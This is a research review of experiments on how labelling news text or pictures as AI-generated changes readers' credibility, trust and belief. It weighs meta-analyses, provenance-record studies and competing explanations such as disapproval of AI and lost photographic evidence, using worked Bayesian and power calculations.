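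A 2026 meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park, which combined 41 effects from 31 studies, found that labelling news as written by AI rather than by a human made both the message and its source slightly less credible to readers, a statistically significant difference. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) had earlier found a small negative effect on credibility across 30 experiments. A Social Science Research Council summary of a 2026 report on content labels also describes modest average falls in credibility that vary widely with the medium and the design.

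The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about how the true author affects the penalty. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when a human had written the articles. Wang and Huang found a more negative effect when a machine had written them, though for evaluations of the news and not for credibility. Both meta-analyses compared studies that also differed in topic, year and type of software. Altay and Gilardi randomly assigned the same label to human and AI versions of the same stories, and the penalty was about equal. Their result is better evidence, at least for headlines, that the true author matters little.

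*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, the 2026 review by Lorena Licenji and Julian Hoxha, casts more doubt on a consistent penalty. They judged the studies too different to average, so they recorded the direction of the result in each study that reported enough detail. They treated provenance (whether AI or a human wrote the news, or appeared to have written it) separately from disclosure (whether readers received an explicit notice).

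| What the studies tested | Studies | Negative | No effect | Mixed or conditional | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance, effect on credibility | 28 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Provenance, effect on trust | 15 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Disclosure, effect on credibility | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Disclosure, effect on trust | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Counts like these can suggest that there is no effect even when the same real penalty exists in every study. The median sample in the review was about 336 people. If 28 experiments of that size, each with two equal groups, all had a true penalty of 0.15 SD, each would have only a 28% chance of a significant result, so about 8 would report a penalty and 20 would report no effect. A meta-analysis of the same experiments would detect the penalty easily, because averaging them would reduce the standard error from about 0.109 SD to 0.021 SD (0.109/√28), putting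 the average about seven standard errors below zero.

But small samples can't explain the six positive results. If the true penalty were 0.15 SD in every study, a significant result in the opposite direction would almost never occur. Some of the variation must be real or come from differences in what the studies compared. The review warns against reading the counts as proof that AI carries no penalty.

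The studies also differ in whether they kept the text the same. Some provenance studies compare an AI-written article with a different, human-written one, so they can't separate the label's effect from differences in writing quality. In the headline experiment, people rated ChatGPT's unlabelled headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, and the label lowered their ratings by 0.21 points. A study that compared labelled ChatGPT headlines with the unlabelled originals would have found almost no difference, even though the label had a clear effect.

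The comparison group also matters. Kim and colleagues pooled attribution studies, in which one group is told that AI wrote the text and the other that a human did. Disclosure studies usually compare an AI label with no label. Readers without a label are often unsure who wrote a text. Among those who saw no author for the policy messages, 39% thought a human had written them, 31% thought AI had, and the rest did not know. A human label removes that doubt and may itself make the text more credible. In the same experiment, perceived accuracy was 1.26 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, but only 0.37 points lower than with no label. Neither difference is significant, but they illustrate why attribution studies will tend to find larger penalties than disclosure studies.

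Gallegos and colleagues point out that the relevant comparison for labelling laws is between an AI label and no label, because the laws require a notice on AI content but not on human work. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment falls between this design and one that compares AI labels with human labels. All participants first read that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled, so for the group that saw no labels, the missing label implied a human author.

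The review's rules for including studies also account for part of the disagreement. It covers only English-language research on news that was found in two databases and available in full text. The reviewers could not obtain 29 of the 110 reports they looked for. The introduction cites Altay and Gilardi's experiments and an American experiment by Toff and Simon, but the list of ten disclosure studies omits them. In Toff and Simon's experiment, readers found labelled articles less trustworthy but no less accurate. Several of the ten studies, including a set of interviews and a survey of attitudes, did not test a label experimentally. The largest sample in the review is about 2,159 people, smaller than in either Altay and Gilardi's second experiment or the British one.

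An AI label most likely makes text slightly less credible on average, with an effect that varies considerably between settings. The meta-analyses support this, as do the large experiments that compared the same text with and without a label. The review's counts are good evidence that the effect varies, but they are of little use for estimating its average size.

### How far the evidence on text applies to pictures

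The experiments with text make it less likely that the belief penalty for AI/true posts is specific to pictures or to one survey. They found a small fall in belief in true claims with a different kind of label, in two countries, and among both a random sample of the public and online volunteers. Belief also fell when human-written headlines were wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

A label on text bears much more directly on the claim than a label on a picture does. If AI wrote a headline, it may have invented the facts in it, so some extra doubt is reasonable for a reader who knows nothing else about the source. An AI picture beside a headline doesn't show who wrote the headline or whether anyone checked it. Readers who assume full automation would believe a true post with an AI picture less only if they extended that assumption from the picture to the words, as one participant in Adena and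 colleagues' newsletter experiment did.

European law will probably widen this difference, because it exempts text under editorial control from labelling but does not exempt pictures. Where publishers use the exemption, the texts that still carry a label will often be ones that nobody checked, so readers who assume that a labelled text was fully automated will be right more often. A labelled picture could still lead readers to assume that the headline beside it was fully automated, even when an editor had carefully checked it.

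Pictures can also serve as evidence in a way that headlines can't. A photograph of a burning ballot box gives readers a reason to believe that someone set fire to it, and they lose that reason when they learn that AI made the picture. Labelling a picture as AI-generated could therefore lower belief in the story even among people who are sure a human wrote it. Experiments with text cannot detect this effect, and Altay and Gilardi caution that their results may not apply to images or video.

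Altay and Gilardi's two experiments and the British one all found a penalty, but none used text alone. The British article included a picture, and the label was meant to cover both text and picture, so the 0.163-point fall may include some distrust of the picture. Altay and Gilardi's headlines also appeared with pictures, but the label in their second experiment read "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence", and perceived accuracy still fell by 0.12 points. Doubt about the text alone was apparently enough to produce a penalty in that experiment.

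## Why would a label on a picture change belief in the claim?

An "AI-generated" label on a picture could lower belief in the accompanying claim in at least five ways. Readers may think the label is a judgment of the claim itself, stop treating the picture as evidence, assume that AI produced the whole post unsupervised, disapprove of AI, or wonder why real news would need an AI picture. The same reader can have more than one of these reactions. They call for different remedies, since clearer wording could help readers who misread the label but not those who correctly conclude that the picture no longer counts as evidence.

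### Taking the label as a verdict

Many notices that platforms attach to posts are warnings. A reader who glances at an "AI-generated" label may see only that the platform has flagged the post, and then judge the claim as if it had been labeled "false".

The best evidence that people confuse a picture's origin with the truth of a claim about it comes from a study of provenance records, the signed histories attached to files under the C2PA standard. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants rated their agreement with a claim about each item from 1 to 5, then saw the same feed with a clickable provenance record on every item and rated the claims again.

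In about half of the feeds, some records were marked "incomplete" or "invalid". "Incomplete" means that someone edited the file in a tool that doesn't support the standard, which can easily happen to an honest photograph. "Invalid" means that someone tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately left these terms unexplained, as a platform might. The table gives the average change in agreement. "Honest" posts are those whose picture or video showed what the claim said it showed.

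| Provenance record | Honest posts | Deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with no other marks | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a feed with other marks | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The "invalid" mark lowered average agreement with honest claims from about 3.8 to about 2.6, so people went from leaning towards the claim to leaning against it. Rating the same posts twice doesn't explain such drops, because agreement with one honest news article fell 0.43 points more among people who saw it with the "incomplete" mark than among those who saw it with a normal record. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with that of the content.

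It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI labels. "AI-generated" is a description and sounds less like a fault than "invalid" or "incomplete" does. The claims were also about the pictures, for instance that a photograph showed a meteor falling into a volcano, so readers who doubted the file had some reason to doubt the claim.

If readers took "AI-generated" to mean "false", it should lower belief about as much as a "false" label does. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, the "false" label had about three times the effect. In *It Works When It Works*, labels changed what people thought about the origin of political images without changing how true they seemed. Most readers therefore don't seem to take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but a minority could. If a third of readers did and the rest ignored the label, its average effect would also be a third of that of a "false"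 label. Researchers could check by looking at how the drop in belief varies across readers. Misreading by a minority would produce large drops in some readers and none in the rest, whereas mild general suspicion would produce small drops in many.

### Losing the picture as evidence

If a label removes the evidence that an apparent photograph provides, belief should fall to what it would have been without a picture. The label would then lower belief only in comparison with an unlabelled AI picture that readers mistook for a photograph.

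*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) supports the idea that convincing pictures increase belief in a claim. In this pre-registered study, people were more likely to believe false headlines when they rated the accompanying AI-generated images as realistic and as strong evidence. But the participants rated the images themselves, and someone who already believes a headline may find its picture more convincing.

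Pictures can raise belief in a claim even when they provide no evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) gave students a few seconds to judge claims about celebrities. Half the students judged "This famous person is alive" and half judged "This famous person is dead". Some names appeared with a photograph of the person at work, such as a politician at a podium. For unfamiliar names, the photograph made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim. They can't have been treating it as evidence that the person was alive, since it also increased belief that the person was dead.

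In another experiment, 70 students judged trivia claims, some of which appeared beside a photograph. For example, "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" could appear with a photograph of macadamia nuts. The photographs again raised belief, mainly for difficult claims. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that other researchers have replicated the effect several times. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that it lasts beyond the first few seconds.

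People probably believe a claim more when it appears with a related picture because the picture makes the claim easier to imagine, and they mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They may also search the picture for details that seem to fit the claim. One participant in a later pilot study accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

This line of research shows that an uninformative picture can inflate belief, but it also gives reason to doubt that losing this boost explains the belief penalty. When Newman and colleagues replaced the photographs with short verbal descriptions of the person, such as their hair or occupation, belief rose by a similar amount. If the boost comes from ease of imagining and not from trust in photographs, a picture labelled as AI-generated should still provide it, because readers can imagine Lady Gaga in *Wednesday* just as easily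 when they know the image is artificial.

The boost also depends on readers seeing some claims with pictures and others without. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight experiments on trivia. In three where participants saw a mixture of claims with and without pictures, related photographs shifted response bias (c) by 0.16 towards "true", enough for a reader who is only guessing to call about 56% of claims true instead of 50%. In two others, with 301 participants each, every participant saw only one type of claim: with related photographs, with unrelated photographs or without any. The estimated effect of related photographs was then −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.07). Every post in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues had a picture, so there was probably little boost of this kind for a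 label to remove. An ordinary feed mixes posts with and without pictures, so the boost could matter more there.

A label might still weaken the boost by drawing attention to the picture. Newman and colleagues point out that people who notice why something feels easy to process tend to discount that feeling. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI label has this effect.

The explanation is therefore more plausible if it is limited to pictures that readers treat as real evidence. If so, a label should reduce belief a lot when the picture seems to record the event, such as ballots on fire, and hardly at all when it is decorative, such as a portrait of someone the story mentions. Belief in a claim with a labelled picture should also fall to the level it would have with no picture, but no lower.

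Bünzli and Eppler come closest to testing this last prediction, in their third climate study. After adjusting for age, gender and politics, trust in the sender was 0.60 points lower on a seven-point scale with a labelled AI picture than with no picture. Losing a picture's boost can't explain why trust fell below its level with text alone, so the label was associated with a real penalty to trust in the sender. Willingness to make sacrifices for the climate did not differ significantly, averaging 4.6 with the labelled picture and 4.8 with text alone. Belief in a news claim could follow either pattern.

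### Assuming that AI worked unsupervised

Readers who see a picture labelled as AI-generated may assume that AI also wrote the headline and that nobody checked it. Adena and colleagues suggest that a labelled AI image in a news article can make people think of automation, cost-cutting and weaker editorial oversight. The label would then reduce belief in the claim by changing what readers assume about the text.

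The best evidence concerns labels on text, where Altay and Gilardi found that the penalty shrank when readers learned that AI had only helped a journalist. The results of *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) seem to fit this finding. In that study, 69 people with training in machine learning rated summaries of research papers. They gave the best ratings to summaries that people had written and a large language model had edited, and the worst to summaries that the model had written alone. But the three versions had different wording, so the readers may have been judging the quality of the writing. They could not reliably tell which version was which, although their guesses about the author did affect their ratings.

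Readers don't always judge a text to be less accurate when they believe AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues found this with policy messages, but the belief may matter more for a short news post that offers no arguments to weigh.

If this explanation is right, a note about the text, such as one saying that a named journalist wrote and checked the story, would remove most of the penalty even if the picture's label stayed unchanged. The note would not restore the picture's value as evidence, so any remaining drop in belief would need another explanation.

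### Disapproving of AI

Some readers may mark a post down because they dislike AI or think using it is improper, without concluding anything about the facts. People also mark down AI work that cannot be true or false, such as paintings. In research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they believed AI had made them. In Dibia's own analysis of 863 critical Amazon reviews, some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Readers who use the term this way could take the label on a picture as a comment on quality.

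The largest body of evidence on disapproval concerns trust in people who admit to using AI. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether disclosing AI use reduces trust in the user, across tasks including communication, data analysis, and art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosure consistently reduced trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In one of them, according to Glessmer (2025), students had less trust in a teacher who disclosed using AI for grading than in one who used a human assistant or one who disclosed nothing.

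Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to weaker legitimacy, meaning a weaker sense that someone is acting in a proper and accepted way. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* examines what that sense consists of. In its vignette experiment, disclosure made people's conduct seem less typical, then less committed and then less authentic, which lowered trust. A second experiment showed the same pattern.

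Glessmer reports that people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted a person who disclosed using AI even less than an AI system that did the same task by itself. If their main worry were that no one supervised the AI, they should have trusted the person more, as readers did the journalist under Altay and Gilardi's definitions. But Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person who used AI, which can fall without lowering belief in a claim. People may resent a teacher for delegating part of the job to a machine and still accept that the grade is correct. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of disapproval but only indirect evidence that disapproval lowers belief in a factual claim.

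Disapproval should persist after readers learn that a journalist checked the story, because checking doesn't make the use of AI more acceptable to them. It should also depend on who reveals the AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. If the same holds for news posts, an identical label should reduce belief more when a platform adds it than when the publisher does. If disapproval accounts for the belief penalty, the penalty should also be larger among people who are hostile to AI, and testing this requires measuring their attitudes.

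### Wondering why real news has an AI picture

Readers know that somebody chose the picture, and may ask why. Most newsworthy events are now photographed, so if a post about a fire in a city centre has only an AI picture, readers may suspect that there was no fire, or that the sender wanted something more dramatic than the real scene. Either suspicion would lower belief in the claim, even in a reader who likes AI, understands the label and assumes that a person wrote the text.

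There is less direct evidence for this explanation than for the others. Bünzli and Eppler suggest that people who know a picture comes from AI may think it was designed to pressure them. In their third study, adding an AI picture to the text made people feel more strongly that the message threatened their freedom to decide. The increase was 0.33 points among those who thought the picture was a photograph and 0.60 among those who saw the label. The first group was self-selected, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

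In their first two studies, schematic AI drawings of the same kinds of disaster provoked less of this feeling than realistic pictures did. The increase was 0.83 points for realistic pictures and a non-significant 0.07 for drawings in the first study, and 0.62 and 0.42 in the second. A drawing is openly an illustration, so readers have less reason to wonder what it is for than they do with a realistic imitation of a photograph.

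If this explanation is right, the penalty should depend on whether readers would expect a photograph. It should be largest for a public event with many witnesses and small for a closed court hearing, a scene from the Middle Ages or a building that does not exist yet. Explaining why there is no photograph should also reduce the penalty, for example with a caption saying that the court did not admit photographers. Such a caption would not make the picture better evidence, or make AI more acceptable to people who object to it on principle.

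### Is the doubt a mistake?

Whether readers are wrong to doubt a labelled post depends partly on how often labelled posts are true. As a made-up example, suppose 60% of the posts in a feed make true claims, AI pictures accompany 5% of the true posts and 20% of the false ones, and the platform labels every AI picture. About 27% of the labelled posts would then be true. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* notes that the prevalence of AI-generated disinformation is uncertain, but that visual disinformation usually serves as evidence for a false claim in the accompanying text.

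Among 1,000 posts, 600 are true and 30 of those have an AI picture. The other 400 are false, and 80 of those have one. Only 30 of the 110 labelled posts are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(true | label) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.03 / 0.11 ≈ 0.27

A reader in this feed who knows nothing else about a post should lower their belief from 60% to 27% on seeing the label. The label doesn't describe the claim, but it is still evidence about it, just as a misspelt sender's address is evidence that an email is a fraud. Doubting labelled posts is a reasonable policy, since someone who rejected all 110 would be right about 80 and wrong about 30, including the announcement about Lady Gaga.

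By the same arithmetic, unlabelled posts become slightly more credible. Of the 890 posts without a label, 570 are true, or 64%. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures. Readers may have treated a missing label as an endorsement, but a reader who updates correctly would also believe these claims slightly more.

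Adena and colleagues apply similar reasoning to news outlets. In their model an outlet has either high or low standards, and a reader starts with a probability π that they are high. The chance that a picture strikes the reader as AI-generated is p_H at an outlet with high standards and p_L at one with low standards. After such an impression, the probability of high standards becomes:

π × p_H / (π × p_H + (1 − π) × p_L)

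This is lower than π whenever p_L is greater than p_H. Losing trust in the outlet is then rational, even if the picture was in fact a photograph. But the model assumes that outlets with low standards give this impression more often, and the experiment did not test this. The researchers developed the model to interpret their results, so its agreement with those results is not an independent test.

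How much doubt is justified depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one part of the invented example at a time.

| Situation | Chance that a post is true before seeing the label | Chance after seeing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 27% |
| AI pictures on 10% of false posts instead of 20% | 60% | 43% |
| AI pictures equally common on true and false posts | 60% | 60% |
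| Source whose posts are true 95% of the time | 95% | 83% |
| Labels on 80% of AI/true posts but only 20% of AI/false posts | 60% | 60% |

The last row matters because labelling often depends on disclosure, and people who want to deceive have a reason not to disclose. At those labelling rates, 24 of the 30 AI/true posts carry a label but only 16 of the 80 AI/false posts do, so 24 of the 40 labelled posts are true. Although AI pictures are still four times as common on false posts, a label is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Readers who know that AI pictures often accompany falsehoods, but forget that honest publishers are more likely to label them, will doubt labelled posts too much.

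In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, correct labels appeared on six true and six false posts, so they didn't indicate whether a post was true there either. Participants didn't know this and presumably relied on expectations formed outside the survey. Doubting a post because of its label was a mistake in the survey but might have helped them elsewhere.

Mild suspicion of AI pictures is enough to produce a small drop in belief. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in misleading posts by a little over 0.2 SD. If 60% of readers believe a claim, 0.2 SD is about 10 percentage points. A Bayesian reader who thought AI pictures were 1.5 times as common on false posts as on true ones would drop from 60% to 50%. The observed effects therefore don't suggest panic, although their size can't show that readers reason this way.

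The five explanations differ in how well they justify readers' doubt. Readers who take "AI-generated" to mean "false" misunderstand the label. Readers who stop trusting a picture because it turns out not to be a photograph are reasoning soundly. If an uninformative picture had made the claim more believable, losing that effect is an improvement, even when the claim is true. Assuming that the AI was unsupervised or that the publisher had a suspicious motive is reasonable only to the extent that publishers really behave that way. Disapproval of the sender's conduct may be fair, but it is a reason to doubt the claim only if senders who use AI are also more careless with facts.

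### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Researchers most need to compare belief in a true claim shown with a labelled AI picture to belief in the same claim shown with no picture. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that does this for news.

Even that comparison would leave some ambiguity. If belief were equal with a labelled picture and with no picture, the label might have cancelled the picture's boost, or the boost might have remained while disapproval lowered belief by the same amount. A further group could see the same picture labelled as an artist's illustration. Neither label presents the picture as a record of the event, so both should lower belief equally if only the lost evidence matters. A larger drop with the AI label would suggest that something specific to AI also lowers belief.

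| Explanation | Useful comparison | Result that would support it | Nearest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label taken as a verdict | AI label and "false" label, looking at individual readers | A few large drops and many of zero | Altay and Gilardi, but only averages and for headlines |
| Picture lost as evidence | Labelled picture and no picture | Belief falls to the text-only level and no further | Bünzli and Eppler, for trust and climate support |
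| Unsupervised AI assumed | Labelled picture with and without a note that a journalist wrote and checked the text | The note removes the penalty | Altay and Gilardi, for labels on text |
| Disapproval of AI | "AI-generated" and "artist's illustration", both with the note about the journalist | Only the AI label lowers belief | Schilke and Reimann, for trust in people who use AI |
| No good reason for an AI picture | Labelled picture with and without a reason for using it | The reason removes the penalty | None for news claims |

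An experiment of this kind should mix posts with and without pictures, because the boost from uninformative photographs disappears when people see only one kind. With four groups (no picture, an unlabelled AI picture, an AI label and an artist's label) and each person rating one post, it would need roughly 6,300 people to detect a difference of 0.1 SD. Having each person rate several posts could reduce that number considerably.

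## Do readers who dislike generative AI doubt labelled claims more?

If disapproval of AI causes the belief penalty, people hostile to AI should react more strongly to a label than people who like AI. The most direct evidence comes from Lin and Zhang's (2026) *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a Chinese experiment with science posts in which labels lowered the credibility of accurate posts most among people with negative attitudes to AI. However, Lin and Zhang measured attitudes only after people had rated the posts, and they labelled text, not pictures. American research on labelled news suggests that other traits matter too, including how much people know about journalism.

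### What would show that attitudes matter?

Average trust fell consistently across Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, but it could have fallen equally for everyone or only among a minority hostile to AI. To tell which, researchers need to compare the size of the penalty among people with different attitudes. The table shows the share of readers who believe a true claim in two invented cases.

| Readers | Without label | With label | Penalty |
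|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, like AI | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Case A, dislike AI | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Case B, like AI | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Case B, dislike AI | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

In both cases, readers who dislike AI believe the labelled claim less than other readers do. But in case A they also believe the unlabelled claim less, perhaps because they are sceptical of most things they read, and the label affects everyone equally. Only in case B does the label have a larger effect on people who dislike AI. Statisticians call the 8-point difference between the two penalties an interaction, and usually estimate it with a regression:

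belief = b₀ + b₁ × label + b₂ × attitude + b₃ × (label × attitude)

Here "label" is 1 for labelled posts and 0 for unlabelled ones, and a higher attitude score means more hostility to AI. For each extra point of hostility, belief in unlabelled posts changes by b₂ and the label's effect changes by b₃. If labels reduce belief because readers dislike AI, b₃ should be negative.

Researchers should measure attitudes to AI before participants see any labels. Someone who has just doubted several labelled posts may conclude that they dislike AI, or say so to appear consistent, in which case the doubt has produced the attitude. Ideally, researchers would ask about attitudes days earlier, since asking immediately before the posts could remind people of their dislike.

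Interactions also require large samples. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 780 people in total to detect an average effect of 0.2 SD. If half the participants like AI and half dislike it, detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between their penalties requires four times as many people, or about 3,100. More are needed because each penalty is estimated from only half the sample, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds to the uncertainty.

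The scale can also create or hide an interaction. Suppose a label lowers belief from 50% to 42% among people who dislike AI, and from 90% to 86% among people who like it. The first drop is twice as large in percentage points. On the bell-curve scale used in signal detection theory, both drops are 0.2 SD, so there is no interaction.

Even a clear interaction between attitude and label does not prove that attitudes cause the difference in how readers respond to the label, because researchers can randomly assign labels but not existing attitudes. People who dislike AI may also be older, know more about how publishers use it or trust platforms less, and any of these traits could make them react more strongly to a label. To adjust for age, for example, the regression needs an interaction between age and the label, because including age alone adjusts only for differences in overall belief. Researchers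 can make this adjustment only for traits they have measured.

A stronger test would randomly assign some readers to something meant to change their attitude to AI. Wang and colleagues came close in their British experiment, in which some participants read an introduction to generative AI. The team had expected it to activate negative associations, but the penalty shrank, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers have a hidden dislike of AI that a reminder brings out. However, the introduction also gave people information that many of them lacked. Of those who read it, 53% said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or were unsure how much they had heard. The team did not ask whether the introduction changed how people felt about AI, so the experiment can't show how a change in attitude would affect belief in labelled claims.

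### Science posts on Chinese social media

Lin and Zhang recruited 433 people online between March and May 2024 and showed each of them eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four posts were accurate and four were false. Half concerned food safety, such as whether certain foods cause cancer, and half concerned heart health and eye disease. The researchers took the topics from an official Chinese website that debunks scientific rumours, and used GPT-4 to write both versions.

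Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice at the top, which read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The notice was always correct, because GPT-4 had written every post. Participants knew beforehand that some posts were incorrect, and rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

The next table shows how credible each kind of post was compared with labelled accurate posts. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of Lin and Zhang's regression.

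| | Without label | With label | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |

Without labels, people rated accurate posts 0.84 points higher than false ones. With labels, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher than accurate ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ratings of accurate posts fell by about 5% of the scale's range, similar to the 4% that Altay and Gilardi found in their first headline experiment. Ratings of false posts rose by about 18% of the range, an unexpected direction and an unusually large change.

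After rating all eight posts, participants answered eight questions about the drawbacks of AI, including its ethical problems, errors and effects on society. Their answers gave each person a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. Lin and Zhang tested whether these scores predicted the difference between a person's ratings of labelled and unlabelled posts. The columns below show the label's estimated effect for people whose scores were one SD below average, at the average and one SD above average.

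| Posts | Score of 1.77 | Score of 2.47 (average) | Score of 3.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, food | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Accurate, disease | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| False, food | +1.42 | +1.05 | +0.69 |

People with more negative attitudes towards AI penalised accurate posts more for carrying the label, whether the posts were about food or disease. The label also boosted false posts about food less among these people. Attitudes did not significantly change the label's effect on false posts about disease.

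Lin and Zhang call the influence of attitudes asymmetric because negative attitudes deepened the penalty for accurate posts but did not eliminate the boost for false ones. However, in all three significant results, hostility to AI made the label's effect more negative or less positive, as we would expect if readers were averse to AI, whatever caused the boost for false posts.

The experiment tested whether the label's effect varied with attitudes to AI, but it measured those attitudes after participants had seen the posts. Participants who found labelled posts less credible may have rated AI more negatively as a result. The estimate is also imprecise. For accurate food posts, each extra point of negative attitude was associated with a 0.21-point larger credibility penalty from the label, with a standard error of 0.09, so the true figure could be close to zero or almost twice as large.

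Few participants were strongly hostile to AI. The average score was below the neutral midpoint of 3, and the "more negative" column describes people who were only just above it, so the comparison is mostly between people who like AI and people who are close to neutral. Readers who strongly dislike AI may react much more strongly, but this sample can't show whether they do.

### Why did labelled false posts seem more credible?

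Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective and competent but cold, so an AI label could make a factual-sounding falsehood more credible and a careful scientific explanation less credible. They add that favourable attitudes to AI in China may have strengthened the impression of objectivity, and call for comparisons between countries to test this. For the food posts, the smaller boost among people with negative attitudes fits this account. But the people with the most favourable attitudes did not find accurate posts more credible with a label, as they should have if a good opinion of AI raises credibility.

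The instructions to GPT-4 may explain part of the result. The researchers asked it to write the accurate posts in a conversational style, keeping the core scientific arguments of a debunking article. They asked it to make the false posts pseudo-scientific and to include the logical fallacies of real misinformation. The posts therefore differed in style and argument as well as accuracy. Readers could have produced the same pattern by responding to style, for instance if they thought AI was suited to short factual claims but not to explanations.

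The word "detected" might also have mattered, since it suggests that a system inspected the post. Some readers may have assumed that the inspection would have caught false claims too. That assumption alone can't explain why accurate posts lost credibility under the same notice.

With only two false posts on each topic, a single post could have strongly influenced the results. The boost was 1.05 points for the food posts, and since the average across both topics was 0.71, it must have been roughly 0.4 for the disease posts. When Lin and Zhang repeated their analysis adjusting for differences between posts, the posts' own characteristics made no significant difference to credibility. They acknowledge that eight posts give this check little power. The check also seems to cover how credible each post was overall, not whether the label affected some posts more than others.

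Experiments with pictures have found no such boost. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in misleading posts in both experiments, which used 14 and 29 posts. Belief in false claims with AI pictures also fell in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The use of text does not clearly explain the difference, because Altay and Gilardi's labels lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines about as much as that of true ones.

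The boost for false posts is best treated as an isolated finding until someone replicates it with more posts and in another country. The penalty for accurate posts is much more credible because several other experiments found one of similar size. The link between attitudes and this penalty is therefore the more useful part of the study, despite the late measurement.

### Knowledge of journalism and of AI

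In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon first asked 1,483 Americans how much they trusted the news media and gave them four quiz questions about how journalists gather and edit news. Each participant then read one of three articles written by a start-up's AI system, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or a criminal investigation into Hunter Biden. The articles carried the name of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press", and some versions had a label explaining that the news organisation had used AI.

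The label lowered the outlet's average trustworthiness rating from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 (about 0.17 SD). Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and people who knew more about journalism. Among those with the least trust or knowledge, the label made no significant difference. Toff and Simon had expected people who distrusted journalists to see AI as an improvement, but found no sign of this.

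This result suggests that readers can react badly to a label without being particularly hostile to AI. Readers who know how reporters check a story may see the label as a sign that the outlet skipped those checks, while those who think journalists make things up have less trust to lose. But people who distrust the news may also have already rated the outlet so low that their ratings had little room to fall. The sample also included relatively few of them, which limits what the experiment can show about this group.

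Readers rated the articles' accuracy almost the same with the label (an average of 2.03 on a four-point scale) as without it (2.06). Neither trust in news nor knowledge of journalism changed the label's effect on these ratings. The experiment therefore shows which readers think less of an outlet that uses AI, but not that these readers doubt its claims more.

Toff and Simon asked about AI only at the end. About 40% of people thought AI did a worse job than people at writing news articles, 33% thought it did about the same and 11% thought it did better. Among those who had heard a lot about AI in newsrooms, 16.4% thought it did better, compared with 8.9% of the others.

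Kim and Ryoo (2026) argue in *The literacy paradox* that AI literacy amplifies biases in how people evaluate AI-generated news articles. People who understand the technology may know more reasons to distrust a labelled article, such as language models' tendency to invent facts. They may also apply their general opinion of AI more confidently to an article it doesn't fit.

*Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that neither students' self-reported AI literacy nor their attitudes to AI significantly changed how they responded to labels presenting exam questions as AI-generated or human-generated. In the experiment, 140 students gave more than 5,000 ratings of how relevant the questions were. The estimate for attitudes (−0.08) leaves more room for a real difference than the estimate for literacy (−0.01); both had a standard error of 0.05. But judging relevance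 is different from judging truth. Students can often tell for themselves whether a question fits their course, whereas readers of a news post usually can't check the claim on the spot, so they have more reason to rely on what they think of AI.

### Age, politics and personal use of AI

Gallegos and colleagues tested whether the effect of labels on persuasion depended on age, education, political party, experience with AI tools or prior knowledge of the policy. Only age appeared to matter. Among older participants, messages with the AI label were 3.13 points less persuasive than messages with the human label, on a scale from 0 to 100. This result was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044).

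That is weak evidence that older people penalise AI labels more. The comparison was with a label naming a human expert, so the gap could come from greater respect for experts as well as from distrust of AI. A significant effect among older people and a non-significant one among younger people doesn't establish that the two groups differ, because the estimates may be close.

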